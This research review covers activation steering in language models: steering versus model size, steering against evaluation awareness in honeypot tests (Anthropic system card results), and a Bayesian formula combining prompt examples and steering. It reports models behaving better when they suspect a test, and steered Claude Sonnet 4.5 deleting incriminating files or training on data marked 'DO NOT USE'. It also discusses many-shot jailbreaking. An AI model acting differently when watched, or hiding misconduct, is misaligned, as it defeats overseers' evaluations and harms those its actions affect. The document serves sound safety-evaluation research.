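*Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that 12 of 100 SAE features failed to steer Gemma 2 2B at the strengths tested, compared with 2 of 75 in the 9B version. The paper used layer 20 in both models, but layer 20 is about three-quarters of the way through the smaller model and less than halfway through the larger one. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) found that steering had a clear effect in five models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, and found no detectable trend with size among Qwen3 models up to 14 billion. These results do not support a general rule that larger models resist steering.

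Such a rule would not explain ESR anyway. McKenzie and colleagues adjusted the steering strength until each model's first attempts were about equally bad, which removes differences in how hard the models are to push off topic. The ESR rate measures what the models do after those first attempts.

Differences in steering depth are a more specific problem for their comparison. They steered Llama-3.3-70B at layer 33 of 80, which left 47 layers after the intervention, whereas the smaller models had 10 to 24. They chose layer 33 partly because ESR was easier to interpret there, even though the SAE came from layer 50. The 70B model also differs from the others in its training, and McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of size from those of architecture and training. Steering the 70B model later, at the same relative depth as Llama-3.1-8B, would at least show how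 much of its advantage depends on the layer.

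## Steering a model to believe it is not being tested when the prompt suggests it is

Developers use honeypots to check how a model behaves under temptation. These are invented scenarios that let the model misbehave without apparent risk. In one, the model works for a company, finds evidence of its own misconduct, and could delete the files during a maintenance window when the system logs nothing. If the model infers from the prompt that the scenario is a test, its refusal to misbehave may not show what it would do in real use.

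Telling a model that it is being tested can change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) told Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that a honeypot was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour", and the share of runs in which it cheated fell from 34% to 7%. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick test in one environment, but models' ability to recognise tests already affects what developers publish. Anthropic held back its full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. It explains, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, that the model often said it recognised them as tests.

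Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and researchers call it verbalised when the model states it. Asking the model whether it suspects a test is a poor way to measure this awareness because the question itself suggests one, as *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) notes. Some testers therefore leave the prompt's test cues in place and steer against the model's internal representation of being tested.

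### A habit planted so that the right answer is known

Nobody knows how an ordinary model would have acted if it had believed a honeypot was real, so there is no baseline for the steered behaviour. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin, Marks and colleagues (2025) solved this problem by training a model to write type hints, a harmless habit that it showed mainly in tests. Type hints are optional notes in Python code about what kind of value a variable holds.

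Researchers first trained the model on documents that said it uses type hints during evaluation but not in deployment, and that it knows one particular cue always means a test. They then had it generate code in evaluation settings and trained it on the answers that contained type hints.

The steering vector came from the original model, before any of this training, so it cannot encode the link between tests and type hints that the model learned later. The vector is a difference of mean activations at the last token. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026), which reused the method, describes 16 pairs of prompts that set the same task but frame it differently, for example as coming from a real user or from an AI evaluator.

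When the prompt contained the cue that signals a test, steering toward deployment made the model write code as it did when deployed. Telling the model in the prompt that it was deployed was much less effective. The model had learned that the cue always means a test, so it had reason to discount a statement to the contrary.

If steering had only stopped the model from saying it was being tested, the model would have kept writing type hints. The drop in type hints is therefore better evidence of a changed belief than a drop in stated suspicion would be. But the awareness it learned in training may be unusually easy to steer, because it came from documents that spell out the difference between evaluation and deployment, and the paired prompts differ in the same way. A model that becomes suspicious because of an implausible company mailbox may represent its suspicion quite differently.

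### Fourteen vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) applies this kind of steering to a commercial model with no planted habit. The researchers collected 14 vectors that might represent or support evaluation awareness. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from contrasting pairs of prompts, such as one about an assistant being tested in a simulated conversation and one about an assistant simply having a conversation.

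They steered away from each vector at every token position, including those with the cues. They adjusted the strength by hand to get the largest effect without serious damage, and excluded answers that a classifier marked as garbled.

| Scenarios | Mentions a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector | about 11% |
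| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few percent at most | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the honeypots, all 14 vectors significantly reduced how often the model mentioned a test. Their effect on its actions was much less consistent, and most vectors produced misaligned actions on between 0 and 5 of the 100 prompts.

The researchers also steered with ten random SAE features of the same length as the chosen ones. These also reduced mentions of a test, but by less, and never led to a misaligned action. Some of the drop in stated suspicion may therefore be an effect of any disturbance to the model, but the misaligned actions are harder to explain that way. The comparison is weaker for the four vectors from paired prompts, because their lengths varied and the random features matched only the length of the chosen SAE features.

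One of those four produced the card's clearest example. In a scenario where the model had been sharing a company's techniques with students, the unsteered model refused to delete the evidence. When steered away from "testing", it completed its routine tasks and then deleted the incriminating files. The unsteered answer had not mentioned a test, so steering cannot have changed the behaviour by suppressing such a mention. Anthropic takes this to suggest that unspoken awareness of being tested had contributed to the refusal. But the steered model deleted the files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual for misaligned answers in these scenarios, and Anthropic acknowledges that steering may just have degraded its reasoning.

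Steering had a larger effect on a version of Sonnet 4.5 saved earlier in training. Nearly every vector cut its mentions of a test to zero, and in some cases its rate of misaligned actions on the honeypots rose above Claude Sonnet 4's. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness explains part of the improvement in behaviour over training, and that the final model also improved in other ways.

Steering at a lower strength had similar effects in 50 scenarios with longer conversations, where another model played the user and the surrounding systems. Several vectors reduced mentions of a test and increased concerning behaviour, and the strongest effects were well outside the range for random features. The model mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

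### What later system cards report

Anthropic has since used the method on newer models. *avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering* quotes the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, which reports only "modest increases" when researchers suppressed representations of evaluation awareness during a range of alignment tests.

Anthropic suppressed three vectors in Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the findings in the model's system card, the model then cooperated more with misuse, but its deception and power-seeking changed little. Even when steered, it behaved better than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

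In the June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on behaviour so far are again modest. In the Mythos 5 card from the same month, Anthropic reports that new, more detailed measurements show the model does not always say when it is aware of being tested.

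By November 2026, the emphasis had moved to counting how often evaluation awareness appears. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure for Mythos 5.2. An investigator uses interpretability tools to review each test conversation, and a judge rates the evidence of awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of conversations, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

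cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. A score of 6 does imply some influence, but it leaves open whether the model would have chosen differently if it had thought the situation was real. Steering experiments address that question, provided that steering changes what the model believes.

### Belief, habit or disturbance

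When a steered model stops mentioning a test, it may no longer represent the situation as a test. It may also still represent it as a test but no longer tend to say so, just as a model can stop mentioning a visible object that it still encodes. Or the vector may have disrupted the model's reasoning so much that it notices or discusses little of anything.

Like the Sonnet 4.5 card, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) uses random vectors to check for disruption. It reports that steering Llama-3.1-8B in three layers along a direction contrasting evaluation with deployment changed behaviour on three tasks, while matched random vectors reproduced none of the effects.

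General accuracy also matters, since a model can reason worse without garbling its text. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* measured modest drops in general capabilities at the steering strength it used. The classifier for the Sonnet 4.5 experiments removed nonsensical answers, but it would have kept a fluent answer from a model that had stopped thinking about ethics.

It is hard to tell whether steering has changed a model's belief that it is being tested or only made the model less likely to mention it. Mentions can change for reasons that have little to do with belief. For example, Mythos Preview made about 30% more comments about being tested than Opus 4.6 did. Anthropic attributed this mostly to Mythos Preview refusing more often and wording its refusals differently, and less to a change in how it reasons about tests.

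Heidari and colleagues measured how strongly the internal signal correlates with the comments. They projected the activations of six open models onto the direction from the 16 pairs. At each model's best layer, the projection correctly distinguished a random benchmark prompt from a random ordinary user request more than 70% of the time. They then had GPT-5.4 rate the answers to 1,000 benchmark prompts from 0 to 3 for how clearly they showed awareness of a test. The projection barely predicted these ratings. The strongest rank correlation was 0.188, in Qwen3-32B, and random directions reached 0.134 in the same model.

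These correlations look weaker than they are because the models rarely mentioned a test. Only about 5% of Qwen3-32B's answers were rated above 0. Even if the projection had ranked all of these above the rest, the correlation would have been only about 0.39. The projection's small margin over random directions is a better reason than the low correlations to doubt that it predicts what the model says.

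When Heidari and colleagues steered models along the same direction toward "evaluation", the average rating rose by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. A vector can therefore control comments about testing even when its direction hardly predicts them in normal use. One reason may be that a vector built from prompts about evaluators makes words about evaluation more likely, whatever the model believes. Steering toward "deployment", which contradicts a test prompt, did not consistently lower the ratings, but they were already close to zero.

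A direct classification task avoids the problem of interpreting a model's silence, since the model has to answer either way. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, steering made Llama-3.1-8B worse at distinguishing evaluation from deployment contexts. This suggests that the vector affects whether the model recognizes evaluations as well as whether it mentions them. However, part of the decline may come from the general loss of accuracy, and classifying a given context differs from holding a belief about one's own situation.

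A model's actions are better evidence than its comments of whether it believes it is being tested, but they aren't conclusive. In the longer Sonnet 4.5 conversations, steering settings with fewer mentions of a test tended to have more concerning behaviour. Anthropic suggests that an underlying awareness of being tested might cause both the comments and the good behaviour, or that writing the comments might itself make the model behave better. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by deleting only the sentences about testing from unsteered answers and letting the model continue. If it then misbehaved as often as it does under steering, removing the comments would be enough to explain the effect.

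### When the vector carries more than the belief

A vector can also change behaviour by affecting something other than awareness of a test. Anthropic thinks its vectors are unlikely to mix evaluation awareness with ethical conduct, because the paired prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour and the SAE features don't appear to encode ethics.

The effect of suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature is harder to interpret, because a model needs some suspicion to notice wrongdoing in real use. With this feature suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 trained a content filter on user data marked "DO NOT USE". It evidently still understood the rule, since it wrote that it was violating the policy, but it went ahead for the sake of performance. It may have stopped expecting the scenario to be a test, or given the rule less weight, in which case it would break the rule in real use too.

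To distinguish these, researchers could apply the same vector to equally tempting prompts that the model already believes are real. A vector that only removes the model's belief that it is being tested should not change its behavior there. The financial-crimes scenarios come closest to this experiment. The model mentioned a test in only 10% of them, and steering never led to a misaligned action, as expected if the vector works by changing that belief. But the model had also behaved well in all of these scenarios before steering, so they may not have tempted it.

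Anthropic also looked for the link without steering, so that disturbance from steering could not explain it. It took 1,000 answers to the honeypots from the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 and excluded those that mentioned a test. In the rest, the activity of four SAE features related to fakery and fiction predicted whether the model had misbehaved slightly better than chance, even when the features were measured only on the prompt. Unspoken awareness may therefore have a small effect in normal use, although scenarios that look more artificial may also be less tempting.

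Even if steering does change a model's belief, the model may not behave worse. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that suppressing test awareness made some open models safer, while Qwen3 complied with more harmful requests. Steering could also give the model a new reason to be suspicious. *avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering* points out that a model may notice the intervention, making it impossible to tell whether noticing it affected the behaviour. Some models can report injected concepts when asked, so testers could steer a model toward "deployment" and ask whether it notices an injected concept. They could ask in a separate run so that the question does not affect the test itself.

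## A formula for how evidence and steering add up

Most experiments on steering test a few strengths against a fixed piece of evidence. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) varied both the strength and the amount of evidence. They put up to 128 examples of a behaviour into the prompt, steered the model towards or away from that behaviour at many strengths, and fitted a formula for the probability that the model would show the behaviour. The formula builds on Bayes's rule, the standard way to revise a probability in light of evidence.

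### Prior, likelihood and log odds

Suppose a box holds eight fair coins and one coin with heads on both sides. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it repeatedly. Before the first toss, the odds that it is the two-headed coin, called the prior odds, are 1 to 8. The two-headed coin always lands heads and a fair coin does so half the time, so each head is twice as likely if the coin is two-headed. Under Bayes's rule, each head multiplies the odds by this factor of 2, called the likelihood ratio. After one head the odds are 2 to 8, and after three in a row they are 8 to 8, a probability of 50%.

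Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. The prior log odds are ln(1/8), or −2.08, and each head adds ln 2, or 0.69, so three heads bring the total to zero. The following formula turns log odds L back into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

Log odds of 0 give 50%, 2 gives 88% and 4 gives 98%. On the negative side, −2 gives 12% and −4 gives 2%.

Adding seven more two-headed coins to the box before the draw also makes the odds even, because the prior odds are then 8 to 8 before any toss. Bigelow and colleagues propose that examples in a prompt act like tosses, while steering acts like changing what is in the box.

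### Building the formula

In one of their tasks, the prompt contains sentences from financial news, each labelled positive, neutral or negative. The researchers rotated the labels, so every sentence with good news might be labelled "neutral". The model then has to label a new sentence. The formula gives the log odds that the labels follow the rotated scheme rather than their ordinary meanings.

The formula's first term, b, is the log odds without examples or steering. It is negative here because the model learned the labels' usual meanings in training.

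The second term is the evidence. Every example fits the rotated scheme and contradicts the ordinary one, so if all examples counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to their number, N. Earlier studies found that each additional example helps less than the last, so Bigelow and colleagues let the nth example add an amount proportional to n^(−α). These amounts sum to roughly γN^(1−α), where γ is a constant and α is an exponent unrelated to the steering strength, m. With α = 0.5, four examples provide twice as much evidence as one, and sixteen provide four times as much.

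This discount does not come from Bayes's rule. An ideal reasoner would count independent examples equally, just as the hundredth toss of a coin is as informative as the first.

For the steering term, Bigelow and colleagues assume that the model computes its log odds as a weighted sum of the residual stream h, plus a constant. If w stands for the weights and v for the steering vector, adding v at strength m gives:

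w·(h + mv) = w·h + m(w·v)

The number w·v, which they call a, is the same for every prompt. Steering therefore shifts the log odds by a·m however many examples the prompt contains. Since prior odds are the part of the odds that does not depend on the evidence, the researchers describe this shift as a change to the prior. The full formula is:

log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The paper's equations are inconsistent about the sign inside the function that turns log odds into probabilities. In this report, positive log odds always mean the model is more likely than not to show the behaviour. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) uses the same convention when it applies the formula, without the steering term, to models that learn the layout of an arbitrary network from their prompts.

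### Where the evidence overtakes the steering

The model switches from one behaviour to the other where the log odds are zero. Setting the formula to zero and solving for N gives the number of examples at which this happens:

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

This applies only while a·m + b is negative. Otherwise the model favours the behaviour before it has read any examples.

With the invented values a = 1, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the exponent 1/(1−α) is 2 and N* is (4 − m)². Without steering (m = 0), N* is 16 examples. It falls to 4 when steering supports the examples with m = 2, and rises to 36 when steering opposes them with m = −2. The table gives the probability of the behaviour for these values.

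| Examples in the prompt | Steered against them (m = −2) | No steering | Steered with them (m = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 2% | 12% |
| 4 | 2% | 12% | 50% |
| 16 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 36 | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| 64 | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |

Steering changes the probability most near the crossover. With 16 examples, raising m from −1 to 1 takes the probability from 27% to 73%. With 64 examples, the same change takes it only from 95% to 99%, although the log odds rise by 2 in both cases. If the model always gives its more likely answer, even a tiny change in m switches the answer when it moves the log odds across zero.

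The formula also implies that steering at a fixed strength can delay the effect of the evidence but never prevent it, because N^(1−α) keeps growing. Bigelow and colleagues connect this to many-shot jailbreaking, in which a user fills a long prompt with examples of a model giving harmful answers until the model being prompted does the same. Steering against the harmful behaviour would raise the number of examples the user needs. In the invented case, a developer would need m = −6 to hold the log odds at zero against 100 examples and m = −16 against 400, but real models tend to break down at high strengths.

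### The test on language models

The main test used five sets of 1,000 statements that a person with a certain trait or outlook would accept or reject. The sets cover three traits (psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism) and two outlooks (moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning). The model is asked whether it would say each statement and must answer yes or no. The examples in the prompt show an assistant answering as someone with that trait or outlook would.

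The researchers used a difference-of-means vector and added it in the layer where it worked best. The vector could not succeed just by making "yes" more likely, because the matching answer was "no" for half of the statements. Promoting a single word would not be enough in the rotated-label task either, because the correct label depends on the sentence.

For each combination of steering strength and number of examples, the researchers averaged the model's probabilities over 100 randomly chosen sets of examples. They fitted the four constants to the results at most of the strengths and predicted the results at the rest. The table shows the average correlations between predictions and results for the five sets of statements.

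| Model | Probability of the behaviour | Crossover point |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The correlation was 0.96 on the rotated labels, although the model needed many more examples there than for the personas. It was 0.98 for Llama-3.1-70B, which picked up the personas after only a few examples. It fell to 0.87 for traits the models already tended to show, such as an interest in science.

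The correlation of 0.98 is easier to achieve than it looks. Many of the averages lie close to 0% or 100%, so any formula with an S-shaped curve in roughly the right place would correlate well with them. The researchers also held out two or three neighbouring strengths at a time, so most predictions filled a gap between strengths used to fit the formula. Predicting the crossover is harder. In the invented case, N* is the square of a difference, so a 10% error in that difference causes an error of about 20% in the number of examples.

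*In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, by Berczi, Kim and colleagues, tested the evidence term in a different setting. They gave Llama-3.3-70B harmless biographical facts about Hitler as questions and answers, then asked the model who it was. The share of answers that identified the model as Hitler followed the predicted curve and passed 50% at about six facts. Three other sets of facts, about German cities, Israeli dishes and birds, produced essentially no change of persona with up to 90 examples.

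Berczi and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona and gave it prompts in which an assistant answered as an ordinary AI. After light fine-tuning, the first four to eight of these examples made the persona more likely, and further examples made it less likely. The formula cannot produce this reversal, because in it evidence always pushes in one direction. They suspect that the question-and-answer format resembled the fine-tuning data and so evoked the persona before the content of the answers took effect.

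### Strengths at which the sum breaks down

Bigelow and colleagues tested steering strengths from −10 to 10 and report fits to 29 of the 33 values, leaving out the four most extreme. In Llama-3.1-8B, the predicted relation held between about −3 and 3 for the three harmful personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the two nihilistic ones. At much higher strengths, the probability of the matching answer moved towards 50% even when the prompt contained many examples, so neither the vector nor the evidence determined the answer.

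*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the same limit in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. As the steering strength increased, the log odds first rose in a straight line, then levelled off. Xu and colleagues suggest that strong steering pushes the activations outside the region that the later layers learned to process. They multiply the part of the log odds that depends on the activations by a factor that shrinks as the activations leave that region. The resulting curve usually explains more than 95% of the variation, but it has up to nine adjustable numbers, so a close fit is not surprising.

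Xu and colleagues' second measure, the combined probability of the two answers, is more useful for recognising incoherence, because log odds ignore everything else the model might write. If "yes" has a probability of 40% and "no" 10%, the odds are 4 to 1. If steering reduces these probabilities to 0.4% and 0.1%, the odds are still 4 to 1, but the model will write something else 99.5% of the time. The combined probability was highest near m = 0 and declined as steering grew stronger in either direction.

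### Averages, other vectors and other models

Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that the formula fits averages better than individual prompts. The average would rise gradually even if every prompt switched abruptly, as long as the switch points were spread evenly between 4 and 36 examples. Steering can also push the model the wrong way on some prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls these prompts anti-steerable and measures reliability by how common they are. A formula with one value of *a* for every prompt cannot represent them.

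Bigelow and colleagues used only difference-of-means vectors, and in some models, such as phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. They suggest that these models may not represent the concept along a single direction, or at all. The vector may also have been a poor one.

### Does steering really change a prior?

A formula can predict a model's answers without describing how the model reaches them. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested a requirement that any Bayesian learner must meet when the order of its data does not matter. Its predictions should not drift, on average, as it reads data sampled from them. If the learner expects 60% heads, its average forecast should stay at 60% as it reads tosses sampled from its own predictions. In the experiments, language models violated this requirement, and their uncertainty did not shrink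 with more data as Bayesian learning requires.

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested whether steering reproduces what examples do inside a model. They scrambled the examples in prompts for tasks such as English-to-Spanish translation, then restored the right answers with a vector built from prompts with correct examples. If the vector worked by recreating the state that correct examples produce in the layer where it was added, copying that state directly should have worked too. But this had less than 2% of the effect of copying the states in all the remaining layers. The vectors that worked were 26 times as long as the change that correct examples produce in Llama, and 77 times as long in Qwen. In these two cases, steering and examples led to the same answers in different ways. Shih and colleagues chose the cases because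 steering worked well in them, and they built their vectors from the outputs of selected attention heads, so the result may not apply to Bigelow and colleagues' vectors.

More evidence can also reveal differences that don't show in a single answer. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, gave models a record of sixteen coin tosses and steered them once, at the end of the record, towards or away from heads. In most settings, the gap between the two steered predictions was about as large as the gap between predictions after real records with 75% and 25% heads. The researchers then added either sixteen new tosses or a passage about a town library and measured how much of the gap between the steered predictions remained.

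| Model | Steered, after 16 new tosses | Real records, after 16 new tosses | Steered, after the library passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | at most 12% | 42% | 156% to 166% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7% to 24% | 43% | 100% to 107% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 34% to 61% | 29% | 59% to 60% |

In the two smaller models, new evidence almost erased the effect of steering, while irrelevant text did not weaken it. A change to the prior would have lasted, because in the formula evidence can outweigh a·m but never removes it. Li, Wu and colleagues suggest that these models recompute their prediction from the tosses in the prompt, and that steering adds no tosses to the prompt. Qwen3.8-27B kept the effect, possibly because most of its layers carry a running summary forward instead of accessing earlier positions directly. It was the only model of this kind that they steered, so its design may not be the reason.

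Bigelow and colleagues steered throughout the run. When Li, Wu and colleagues did the same, their results were closer to the formula. The shift in Llama-3.1-8B's log odds stayed constant as they added tosses, but in Qwen3.8-27B the shift grew with the number of new tosses. A simple sum cannot describe Qwen3.8-27B, because the vector's effect on it depends on the amount of evidence.

### Blends, source errors and recovery

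The formula covers a choice between two answers. Log odds of zero mean that the model gives each answer half the time, not that it combines them in one description, such as a fish in the water glass. A version with more than two hypotheses could allow for blends. Suppose that a picture gives "horn" a score of 6, "flower" 0 and "flower-shaped horn" 4, and that a flower vector adds 0, 6 and 4. If the blend starts at −1 because such objects are rare, and the other two start at 0, the totals are 6, 6 and 7. The blend has the highest total even though it ranks second in both the picture's scores and the vector's.

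Such a version would need a separate steering effect for every hypothesis, since vectors rarely affect just one. *Stories in Space* (2026), which tracks many concepts while a model reads a story, found that steering for sadness also changed how strongly the model represented anger. Evidence in pictures also does not come as a countable number of examples, so researchers would have to vary it another way, such as by gradually blurring the object.

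The formula partly explains why a model might report an injected concept as something it saw. In the invented case, sixteen examples without steering and four examples with m = 2 both give log odds of zero, so a model that answered from this total alone could not distinguish the vector's contribution from that of the examples. When Gemma-3-27B correctly reports an injected concept as a thought, it must therefore use information that the total leaves out. The formula allows for this because it describes only the probability of an answer.

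Recovery in the middle of an answer is harder to explain with the formula, which holds N and m fixed for the whole response. One could treat each sentence the model writes as a further example. On-topic sentences would then be evidence against the injected topic, which agrees with the finding that steered models stay closer to the question after an on-topic passage. But each off-topic sentence would be evidence for the injected topic and make a return to the question less likely. When a model writes several off-topic sentences and then "Wait, I made a mistake!", those sentences may trigger the correction. To account for this, the formula would need a term for how badly the answer so far fits the request.
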